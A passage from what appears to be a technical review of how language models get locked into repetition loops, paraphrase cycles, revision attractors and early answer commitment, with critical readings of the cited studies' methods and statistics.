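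Shared evidence is the most damaging alternative explanation. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states because they read the same text, and similar lengths because they have the same material to work through. Mehta and Datta used TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, to measure how much the retrieved text overlapped between runs during the first three steps. This overlap predicted the variation in length far better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After they controlled for overlap in the full text, the association between hidden states and length variation was 0.09 and no longer significant.

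Controlling for overlap may remove part of the effect of commitment. If the agents had settled on an approach by step 3, they would run the same searches and find the same documents, so the overlap could result from commitment. The correlations are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, Mehta and Datta suggest giving every run the same documents while leaving its reasoning free to vary.

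Some of the negative correlation may also come from runs that finish at the step being measured. At step 4, 94 questions had at least two runs with a recorded state, but at step 5 only 65 did. For many of the other 29 questions, nearly all runs had probably finished by step 4. Such runs end with the same kind of final action and have similar lengths, which would produce some negative correlation by itself. Leaving out runs that finish at the measured step would test this.

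Cross-run similarity did not predict whether the ten runs gave the same answer (correlation −0.13, not significant). High similarity did not imply a correct answer either. Similarity averaged 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 for the 21 that it consistently got wrong, and the two groups overlapped. The study therefore links similarity to run length and, more weakly, to the sequence of actions, but not to commitment to an answer.

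Mehta and Datta also tried to produce commitment with a prompt. They kept the history of each run up to step 3 and then added either nothing, an instruction to commit to one strategy and follow it through, or a neutral filler with the same number of tokens.

| Added text | Cross-run similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 0.923 |
| Neutral filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 0.902 |
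| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 0.908 |

The filler accounts for more than three quarters of the total rise in cosine similarity, yet run lengths became slightly more variable, if they changed at all. Putting the same words into every context was enough to raise the cosine. The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28 per cent compared with the filler and by 15 per cent compared with no added text. The 15 per cent reduction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy did not improve.

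The instruction also asked the model to state its strategy in the next thought and not to change it. Some of the extra similarity may come from similar wording at step 4, and the steadier run lengths may only show that the model followed instructions. Steering the hidden states directly would be a better test of whether they matter, but in a trial on five questions, steering reduced variation in only two.

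The similarity is somewhat useful as a warning signal. With three partial runs per question, a monitor based on it distinguished the most stable fifth of questions from the most variable fifth with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the comparison didn't include text overlap, the best predictor in the study. Overlap can be measured after step 3 without access to hidden states, so a monitor that uses only the retrieved text might do at least as well.

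### A model repairing its own code

*The Missing Value Function* (Weise, 2026), an interim report posted on Hugging Face by an independent researcher, describes a much smaller experiment that used a similar signal within single runs. Weise had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repair a program with five interdependent bugs. Every 50 tokens, Weise recorded the last token's state at layer 27, near the end of the network, and computed its highest cosine similarity to any state recorded earlier in the run.

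Cosine similarity was high both when the model had found a stable, correct solution and when it was stuck. In Weise's forum post *Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*, interventions that changed the prompt when similarity was high led to 2 successes in 8 runs, compared with 3 in 8 without them. Weise writes that the interventions underperformed, but with five successes in total, the two groups had to differ by at least one. Even 6 successes against 3 would have given a p-value of about 0.3, so the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a useful or harmful intervention.

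Weise also reports two reproducible cases in which the similarity was high but the text varied enough to escape detectors of repeated phrases and code blocks. Those detectors look for repeated text, but a model that keeps rewriting the same program will produce similar passages without exact repeats. A looser measure of overlap, like the one in the agent study, might have caught these cases.

All of this evidence comes from one compressed model and one programming task, in an interim report without peer review. It can be a counterexample to the idea that high similarity identifies a stuck model, but we can't tell from it how often the signal is right, whether the signal adds information beyond the text, or whether acting on it helps.

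### What a cosine result should report

The following details let a reader judge whether a high or rising cosine has anything to do with lock-in.

1. **The recorded state.** Give the model, layer and token position, and whether the software had already applied the final normalisation. The state that produces a token belongs to the position before it. A commenter on the forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* found only moderate similarity between that state and the new token's own state in Qwen2.5-0.5B.
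2. **The comparison.** State which pairs enter the cosine, how many runs there are, and at what temperature the model generated them.
3. **The baseline.** Give the mean and standard deviation for unrelated texts at the same layer and kind of token, and for an untrained copy of the model if the claim is about something learned.
4. **The correction for anisotropy.** Show raw, centred and standardised results, with averages from texts outside the test, and give the share of variance in the largest few directions.
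5. **The tokens.** Repeat the analysis without first positions, punctuation and template markers.
6. **The text.** Compute a text-overlap score for the same pairs, test whether it predicts the outcome better, and report what the cosine adds to it.
7. **Order and length.** Show the result for shuffled states, and match or correct for the length of the runs.
8. **The search.** List every layer, step and threshold examined, and test the chosen one on held-out prompts of a different form.
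9. **The outcome.** Say whether similarity predicts the same answer, a correct answer or only similar behaviour, and include the runs that settled on a wrong answer.

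## Loops and other texts that trap the model

Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same sentence over and over until it reaches its length limit, are easy to recognize. This makes them a useful check on measures of lock-in, because a measure that misses an obvious loop is unlikely to work on subtler cases. The theory is also simple, since the chance of leaving a loop follows directly from the scores the model gives to its next tokens.

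### Why a repeat makes the next one more likely

Suppose a phrase has appeared n times in a text and the same word has followed it every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a way to estimate probabilities from counts, gives odds of n + 1 to 1 that the word will follow again, so the odds are 2 to 1 after one occurrence and 10 to 1 after nine. A good text predictor should behave roughly like this. Transformers have a mechanism for it called induction heads, which are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

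The calculation is the same whether the earlier copies came from the prompt or from the model itself, so each repeat the model writes counts as further evidence that the text is repetitive. Farid credits Xu and colleagues (2022) with showing that the probability of a language model repeating a sentence grows with the number of times the sentence already appears in the context.

### The chance of leaving a loop

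Take the simplest case, in which two tokens compete at every step. One continues the loop and the other leaves it. The logit gap is the difference between their scores, and the softmax gives the probability of leaving at one step as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(gap/T)).

If p is the chance of leaving the loop at each token, the chance of staying for N tokens is (1 − p)^N. With a logit gap of 5 and a temperature of 1, p is 0.0067, and the chance of still being in the loop after 100 tokens is 51 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5 it rises to about 99.5 per cent, because halving the temperature squares the odds of staying at each step, from about 148:1 to 22,000:1.

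A longer text gives the model more chances to leave. Half of all runs will have left after N tokens if Np is about ln 2, or 0.69. When the gap is much larger than T, p is close to exp(−gap/T), so the temperature at which half the runs leave is

T½ ≈ gap / ln(N/0.69).

For a gap of 5, the temperature needed to leave is 1.01 for 100 tokens, 0.52 for 10,000 and 0.35 for a million. It falls slowly, as 1/ln N, so the text has to grow from 100 tokens to 10,000 to roughly halve it.

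In a real loop, sampling any of thousands of other tokens could break the loop at each step. Farid sums exp(−gap/T) over these tokens to get the odds of leaving at that step, then multiplies the chances of staying at each step to get the chance of staying for a whole cycle. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving depends almost entirely on the smallest gap in the cycle. A three-token loop with gaps of 8, 8 and 3 has about a 0.25 per cent chance of breaking per cycle at T = 0.5, nearly all of it at the third token.

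This is the Arrhenius law from physics, in which the rate of escape from an energy well falls exponentially with barrier height divided by noise strength. Here the smallest gap is the barrier height and the temperature is the noise strength. The law follows from the definition of the softmax, so it holds for any model and we can't use it to learn anything about the model's hidden states.

It also assumes the sampler can draw any token. Many systems instead use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9. In the two-token case, the loop token reaches 0.9 by itself once the gap exceeds about 2.2 times the temperature. If that happens at every step, the sampler can't draw a token that leaves the loop, so the loop lasts until the text ends. Plain temperature sampling always leaves some chance of escaping the loop, a result Farid attributes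 to Chen and Wang (2026).

### Barriers that grow with each cycle

The gap grows with every copy. Under Laplace's rule, it would be ln(n + 1) after n copies. If we treat each cycle as a single decision and start after one copy, the loop's chance of lasting another 100 cycles at T = 1 is 2/102, or about 2 per cent, and this chance goes to zero as the text gets longer. At T = 0.5, however, the model has about a 54 per cent chance of never leaving the loop.

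Farid proves that logarithmic growth always produces a threshold temperature of this kind. If the barrier grows by a fixed amount per cycle, the model could stay in the loop forever at any temperature. If the barrier levels off, the model eventually leaves the loop at any temperature above zero, but the expected wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

To find out which case applies, Farid gave 40 short prompts to GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and decoded 320 tokens greedily. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. The median loop length was 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. The median barrier in GPT-2 rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 1, this raises the odds against the strongest competitor from 1.4:1 to about 38:1. The barrier was higher in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared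 and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops.

A curve that levels off gave the best fit for 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia loops, with median final barriers of 4.2 and 3.6. A logarithmic or linear curve fitted the rest better. A run of 320 tokens holds only about 14 cycles of median length, so it would be hard to tell a barrier that has stopped growing from one that is still rising slowly.

Farid used the barriers and the other stored scores to compute how often sampling would break each loop. At T = 0.31, the median chance of staying in the loop until the end of the 320 tokens was 89 per cent in both models. It fell to one half at about T = 0.53 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Pythia. At T = 0.75, it was 6 per cent in GPT-2 and 1.5 per cent in Pythia. These results were consistent with runs that sampled freely from the start, in which 68 per cent of GPT-2 texts and 74 per cent of Pythia texts ended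 in a loop at T = 0.3, and none did at T = 0.9 or above.

The evidence for the 1/ln N law is partly extrapolated. Farid reports that the median T½ in GPT-2 falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles, and that the formula fits this decline closely. But beyond the end of each run, the calculation repeats the last recorded cycle. This assumes a constant barrier, from which the 1/ln N law follows algebraically. Nobody could run the longest case, because 1,024 cycles of 23 tokens come to more than 23,000 tokens and GPT-2 can read only 1,024.

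### Larger models and reasoning models

Farid repeated the analysis on four sizes of Pythia, which share their training data and its order.

| Model | Median final barrier | T½ for 16 cycles | T½ for 256 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Larger models aren't more repetitive overall, even though their loops are harder to leave. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was no more repetitive than most human passages and no more surprising, as measured by a separate model. Pythia-160M wrote coherent text more than half the time only at T = 0.8, while the 410M and 1B models did so from 0.7 to 0.9. These models are tiny by current standards, and Farid leaves open whether the trend continues above a billion parameters.

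Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school arithmetic problems and 1,024 tokens for each. At T = 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, never repeating itself exactly, and 13 of the 18 runs used up their tokens. It got 28 per cent of the answers right at that temperature and 61 per cent at T = 0.6, the setting its developers recommend. With so few problems, the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). But the behaviour resembles the code-repair runs described earlier, in which a model was stuck but its text varied too much for a search for exact repeats to detect this.

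### What the hidden states do in a loop

Loops are the only case in this section where we know how the hidden states behave. At each token, Farid measured the distance between the final-layer state and the state one full cycle earlier, relative to the average length of the states. In GPT-2 the median fell from 0.51 in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth. For states of equal length, those distances correspond to cosines of about 0.87 and 0.9999 between states one cycle apart. In Pythia-160M the distance fell from 0.060 to 0.008. So the states settle onto a repeating path. This also explains why the barriers level off, since the model computes its scores from these states. Cosines between the states of consecutive tokens could miss this pattern, as in the earlier two-step example.

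Recurrence plots also show the loops, though less cleanly. Across ten prompts, GPT-2 had a median determinism of 0.67 at T = 0.3, where nine of the ten runs ended in an exact loop. The median was 0.32 at T = 0.9 and 0.17 at T = 1.6. An ideal loop would score 1. The looping runs may fall short partly because Farid set the threshold so that exactly 5 per cent of each plot was marked. A perfect ten-token loop would need 10 per cent, so half of its marks would be missing and its diagonal lines would have gaps. Hidden loops are therefore unlikely to score near 1 with this method.

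This behavior doesn't require an attractor among the hidden states, because a system that only follows its input, like the toy rule x' = u, also settles into a cycle if the input repeats. The distance between cycles stopped falling at about 0.01, which Farid attributes to the growing context.

### Where the trap is

Farid tried three ways of getting GPT-2 out of its loops. None produced coherent text more often than the best fixed temperature, T = 0.8, at which 82 per cent of texts were coherent.

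The first method raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. Starting from T = 0.3, it cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68 to 6 per cent, but the other 94 per cent were still repetitive. The second deleted the loop back to its first token, banned that token at that position and sampled again. At T = 0.5 this removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature after every token according to how repetitive and surprising the recent text was. It found suitable temperatures without a search, but the share of coherent texts ranged from 21 to 83 per cent depending on where it started.

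Farid concludes that these methods fail because they act on the noise while the trap lies in the context. The conclusion is probably right, but the methods are not the best evidence for it. The first method leaves the detected loop in the text. In a 200-token text, two passes through a 23-token loop make about a tenth of the four-token sequences repeats, which is above the 9.1 per cent cut-off for "repetitive", so many of those texts may have failed because of what they contained before the escape. The second method does change the context, and the exact loops disappeared when it did. The remaining repetition probably came from the low temperature, since even at a fixed T = 0.6 fewer than a quarter of texts were coherent.

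The growth of the barrier is better evidence for the rereading explanation. From one cycle of a greedy loop to the next, the weights stay the same and only the number of copies in the context increases. The loop gets harder to leave as the copies accumulate, which is what the rereading explanation predicts, and no other cause is needed to explain a loop.

Adding or deleting text changes both the words and the cached keys and values, so it doesn't show which of them keeps the model trapped. Farid suggests editing the cache or steering the residual stream as the next step, which could also help separate the two. Another way is to discard the cache and pass on only the words, as several studies of longer texts have in effect done.

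### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round starts from the latest paraphrase alone, so the state is a single text with no accumulated history. This makes the process a much cleaner dynamical system than ordinary generation, and the textbook definition of a cycle applies directly when the model's choices are deterministic.

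Each new paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before, so the wording did not keep drifting from the original. For example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate ended up alternating between a version that called it a "safeguard" and one that called it a "protection".

Wang and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the share of characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. Their score is 1 minus the average distance between paraphrases two rounds apart. It was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the texts recurred only approximately. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for alternation comes from the full grid of distances, in which paraphrases from even rounds resemble one another, as do those from odd rounds.

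A small example shows why a cycle of two is natural. Suppose a sentence has three possible wordings, A, B and C, and the model always picks the one it rates highest, excluding the one it has just read. If it rates A above B and B above C, it follows C with A, A with B, and B with A, so it alternates between A and B and never returns to C.

Wang and colleagues' set-up came close to this because, in each round, they generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and kept the most probable one, which removes most of the randomness. They report that the cycle persists at higher temperatures, although the differences between rounds grow. Over successive rounds, the models assigned higher probability both to the next paraphrase and to returning to the previous one, and alternative paraphrases became less varied.

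The cycle also survived when they picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Hidden states don't pass from one model to another, so the text and the models' shared preferences carried the cycle from round to round. Neither change tests whether the process returns to the cycle after a disturbance. That would require altering one paraphrase and then letting the process run without further changes.

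Similar cycles appeared when models polished a text, clarified it, made its style more formal or translated it back and forth, with scores from 0.65 for the change of style to 0.87 for translation. In translation, the period of two is built into the task because every second text is in the same language, so the result shows only that the versions in each language stay similar. In all these tasks, the convergence is in the wording. The tasks are meant to preserve meaning from the start, and the study doesn't track hidden states.

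### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They used a separate text-embedding model to turn each reply into a vector, then subtracted the average vector for its topic, which left vectors that reflect style and manner more than subject.

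Conversations between copies of the same model began in a shared region of this space and then moved apart, each towards an area typical of its model. Three repetitions with different random seeds ended in similar places, as did conversations in which neither side had a position to defend. These controls make it unlikely that the debate roles or a single unusual sample produced the pattern.

The score meant to show separate basins is much weaker evidence than the plotted trajectories and the repeated runs. It is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies around their centre. Ko and Geiping read any value above 1 as separation, but the score is always above 1 because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both. Two identical groups would score 2, and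 four of the eight models scored below that.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated its own copy. Some of this is expected, because the two replies then come from the same conversation. Shared text doesn't so easily explain why some models moved more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano ended about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, which Claude Haiku did far more than other models when it debated its own copy.

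The recurring pattern is a way of talking rather than an opinion. Grok's two sides ended up with similar embeddings while still disagreeing about the topic. Ko and Geiping also recount a more dramatic case from Anthropic (2025), in which conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. In their own study, Ko and Geiping use the last turn as the end point, so their results show where conversations are after 20 turns but not whether they would stay there. A different partner also influences the model throughout the conversation. To test whether the model returns to its earlier pattern after a temporary disturbance, an experimenter could bring in another partner for a few turns and then put the original one back.

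### Answers that stop changing under revision

Getting stuck does more harm when a model is supposed to improve its own answer. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of revision, each with three models on three sets of mathematics and game problems, for 27 combinations in all. In the first method, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. In the second, it summarises the answer and tries again from the summary. In the third, it keeps twelve answers at a time and writes each new one after reading a random selection of the old ones.

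Under one definition, a set of answers is an attractor if the probability that the next revision falls outside it is below some small threshold, other answers lead into it with high probability, and no smaller set within it meets the same conditions. With a threshold of 0.1, each revision would stay inside with a probability above 0.9. This is a fairly weak requirement, because at exactly 0.9 an answer would stay in the set for ten revisions on average and would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of staying for 56. Such a set is closer to a metastable state than to an attractor in the strict sense.

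On average, 53.8 per cent of runs reached an attractor within the first four states. The figure ranged from 23.3 to 88.7 per cent and was highest for the method that keeps twelve answers. Rance and colleagues grouped answers with text embeddings before estimating these probabilities, so their results show that successive answers stay similar in meaning, though the exact words can vary. Two solutions that differ only in one decisive number might fall into the same group. The researchers didn't examine the models' hidden states.

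Staying in an attractor is desirable if the answer is right. To estimate how often it does harm, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4 per cent of pairs, exactly one of the two attractors contained only wrong answers, so the other run showed that the model could find a correct one. At least 7.7 per cent of the attractors were therefore avoidable mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the comparison misses questions on which both runs got stuck on wrong answers.

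Choosing one of three models at random for every call reduced the share of runs trapped within four states by 21.2 percentage points, compared with using the strongest model alone. The text passed from one model to the next unchanged, so whether a run got trapped depended on the model reading the text as well as on the text itself. Some of the reduction may reflect greater variety, since answers from different models are less likely to fall into the same group. But the mixture also found correct answers to more problems than the same number of independent attempts, so at least part of the extra variety was useful.

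Switching models broke many of these traps, though it did not break paraphrase cycles. Rance and colleagues suggest that wrong answers more often reflect one model's biases, whereas a correct answer follows from the problem and should hold for any model. Their results only partly support this. Simple mixtures of models also abandoned correct answers more often than the strongest model did, and their final accuracy was lower. Only a schedule that balanced mixing against using the strongest model alone improved accuracy, by 2.2 points on one set of olympiad problems.

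## Finding the moment at which an answer becomes fixed

A model can settle on an answer well before writing it, so this kind of lock-in, unlike a repetition loop, may not be visible in the text. To find when it happens, researchers cut off the model's reasoning at successive points and measure which answer the model favours at each one. Commitment is the earliest cut after which the eventual answer remains the favoured one. The lead is the number of tokens between that cut and the written answer.

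### Stopping the model and scoring the answers

Researchers commonly measure the preference at a cut in one of two ways. They either list the possible answers and compute the probability the model assigns to each as a continuation, or append a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and look at what comes next. Both methods measure what the model would answer if it had to answer immediately, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued reasoning.

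Suppose a model works on a yes-or-no question and writes "yes" at token 45. A researcher scores both answers at five checkpoints.

| Tokens written | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 3.5 |

"Yes" is ahead from token 20 onwards, so the simplest rule places commitment at token 20, with a lead time of 25 tokens. If the rule also requires log-odds of at least 2, commitment moves to token 30 and the lead time falls to 15 tokens. If "no" had been ahead again at token 40, neither token would count as the point of commitment. The checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when "yes" moved ahead, which could have happened anywhere between tokens 11 and 20.

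The model favors "no" at token 0 exactly as strongly as it favors "yes" at token 30. Only the rest of the run shows that the early lead for "no" was temporary.

The method gives a commitment date even for a run in which the preference never settles, because every sequence of changing preferences has a last change. If a preference switched six times at random moments, the last switch would come on average 6/7 (86 per cent) of the way through the run. A commitment date therefore means little unless we also know how often the preference changed before it.

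### Commitment time and lead in short calculations

The finite-answer theory of Zhang and colleagues turns this procedure into exact definitions. The score S(y) of a continuation y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An answer a may have several wordings, so its score is

S(a) = log Σ exp S(y), summed over the wordings y of a,

and for a yes-or-no question the preference after t tokens is

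δ_t = S(yes) − S(no).

The onset is the first token at which a program that reads the text can extract the answer. The commitment time is, as described earlier, the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and then keeps its sign until the onset. Then

lead = onset − commitment time.

The value of δ depends on the list of wordings. When Zhang and colleagues used bare labels instead of wordings that completed the whole answer line, the favoured answer stayed the same at 89 to 100 per cent of the points, depending on the task.

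They applied the definitions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 352 small problems. Most asked, in three different wordings, whether the sum of four numbers is even. The rest asked whether one pair of numbers has a larger sum than another. The model had to fill in a five-line template that ended with its verdict. They then repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

| Task | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead | Mean lead in the stricter replication |
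|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same question, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same question, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead was positive in every condition, and in the main experiment it remained positive at a threshold of 8 instead of 2. But the lead can be positive even when the text already contains the answer. In the standard template for the first task, the third line gives the total and the fourth says "even" or "odd". The program ignores both and counts the answer as stated only at the verdict on the fifth line. The median lead in this task was 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the written total to the verdict. A lead of 3 or 4 tokens is roughly the distance from "even" or "odd" to the verdict. Much of the measured lead may therefore come from the template, which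 makes the model state its result and then write a few more words before the verdict.

The results differ on the comparison task, probably because a model can often guess from the prompt which of two sums is larger but can't guess whether a sum is even without doing the addition. The model settled on its answer within about six tokens on average, though only 84 per cent of its answers were correct. Eight of the wrong runs met the definition of commitment, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens.

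Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect commitment without hindsight. Their simple rule stopped as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and had kept its sign at the last three points. In the three versions of the even-sum task, the rule stopped almost at once and predicted the eventual answer 51 to 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The model started with strong preferences that had no basis in the sum, and its preference changed sign between two and seven times per run on average. In the comparison task, the same rule was right 95 per cent of the time. Rules tuned on other runs did better in the stricter replication, where they were right on 89 to 100 per cent of the 19 to 29 new runs per task. However, each of these rules waited until the run had passed a set share of its expected length, so they would be of little use on free-form text.

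A linear probe can also recover the preference from hidden states. At layer 21 of 36, the probe predicted δ with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 on new problems in a format it had been trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on two versions of the even-sum task and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to between 0.73 and 0.77 for two of the versions and to 0.44 for the reworded prompt. The hidden states contain the preference in every format, but no single direction represents it across all of them.

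A probe might predict the preference well just by tracking the model's position in the template, since the preference usually strengthens along the way. To test this, the researchers compressed each hidden state into two short vectors and trained one to carry the preference and the other to carry the position. In the standard format, the preference vector predicted δ with a correlation of 0.94, and the position vector with 0.72. This difference collapsed when they shuffled the training labels, so position doesn't explain everything. But the position vector's high correlation means that the two kinds of information overlap heavily.

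### A boundary inside long reasoning

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, and much of that text could be unnecessary if they commit to an answer early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for early commitment in the open models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. They tested the models on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

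They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, closed it, and asked for the answer. The step confidence p_i is the probability of the first token of whatever answer the model favours after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}.

Every chain of reasoning has a step where confidence rises most, so identifying that step doesn't show that the change is sudden. Two results from gpt-oss-20b are evidence that it is. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, over 3,119 chains, and confidence at most steps was close to either its level without any reasoning or its level after all of it.

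The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every chain. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so these words don't reliably indicate whether the answer is already fixed.

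In many chains, the model made confident guesses before the boundary and later dropped them. In gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, chains with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate runs on the same problem tended to produce the same interim guesses, which suggests that the guesses depended more on the problem than on chance.

The selection of chains affects these results. Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could already solve without reasoning, which removed many of the earliest commitments. They kept only chains in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. They also discarded chains in which two different answers began with the same token, which removed 57 per cent of Gemma's chains on AIME.

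They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this in gpt-oss-20b on AIME, they changed some of the numbers in the reasoning by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept all of the reasoning and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the reasoning off at the boundary and changed numbers before it.

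| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, changes after the boundary | Answer unchanged, changes before the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The comparison favours their conclusion, because the first condition leaves an intact derivation in the text and the second leaves none. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28 per cent of runs. The model therefore does not need the later text to give the same answer, but it still reads that text, and errors there can change an answer that had seemed fixed.

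Scalena and colleagues then trained a small probe on hidden states from MATH-500 to recognise whether a chain had no confident guess, an interim guess or the final one. They stopped the reasoning once the probe had detected the final guess for two sentences in a row. The table shows the results on MATH-500 and on the three tasks the probe was not trained on.

| Model and tasks | Stopped before the boundary | Median delay after the boundary, as a share of the chain | Median share of reasoning saved |
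|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 6% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, new tasks | 3–20% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 16% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma, new tasks | 0% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 2% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B, new tasks | 0–21% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The probe transferred fairly well, although it was better at detecting that the boundary had passed than at locating it. On MATH-500 it identified the exact boundary sentence in only 4 to 27 per cent of chains.

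The headline saving of up to 55 per cent is the best median in this table, while the figure in the paper's conclusion is up to 35 per cent. Stopping early also lowers accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first report of a final guess saved 39 per cent of the tokens and kept 89 per cent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five reports in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent, and stopping early saved only 6 per cent of the tokens. The method still did better than cutting every chain at the same fixed percentage.

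### Choosing a move in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured when a model settles on an action rather than an answer. They gave gpt-oss-20b a text map of a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in its reasoning about each move, they forced it to choose between left, right, up and down. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move never changed.

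Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed an average of six times per decision before it settled. If six changes occurred at random points, the last would usually come later than half-way, so commitment was early by this measure. The comparison is rough because the number of changes varied between decisions. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed at least once more in 8.9 per cent of cases.

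Okcu and colleagues describe the change as gradual, which seems to contradict the sudden boundary found in the same model. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies combine their runs. If each of a hundred runs jumps from 0 to 1 at a different moment, their average rises smoothly. If we instead line up the runs at their largest jumps, the average shows a sudden step. The six changes of preference show instability within runs, but an average curve can't show whether the final change was abrupt.

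Okcu and colleagues asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door at successive points in 46 decisions. Its reports were 82.8 per cent accurate before commitment and 83.0 per cent accurate afterwards. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in whether any of these reports was correct, so the model did not settle on its moves by correcting its picture of the grid. In three failures they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. A commitment can therefore be stable without being based on what the model can correctly report.

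### Wrong answers that settle early

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, used the five-checkpoint method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For multiple-choice questions that the model had got wrong, they scored the options after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its reasoning. The wrong option it eventually chose had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint in 33.8 per cent of the errors, and later in the rest. Because this analysis covers only errors, it doesn't show whether early commitment is more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

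The lead was also small at first. On average, the correct option led by 0.285 to 0.268 before any reasoning, and the wrong one led by 0.285 to 0.266 after the first quarter. The log of the ratio between the latter two values is about 0.07, far below the 2 that Zhang and colleagues require. The wrong option stayed ahead for the rest of the reasoning, but a lead this narrow reflects how the definition works more than how firmly the model held the answer.

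Pan and colleagues reversed some of these errors without changing a word of the reasoning. While the model wrote its final answer, they moved part of its attention from text about the chosen option to relevant parts of the image. Across five sets of questions, this corrected 7 to 18 per cent of the wrong answers and made 1 to 3 per cent of the right ones wrong. Asking for the answer again from the same reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Some wrong answers could therefore still be changed at the last step, though the correction rates cover all errors, not just those that settled early.

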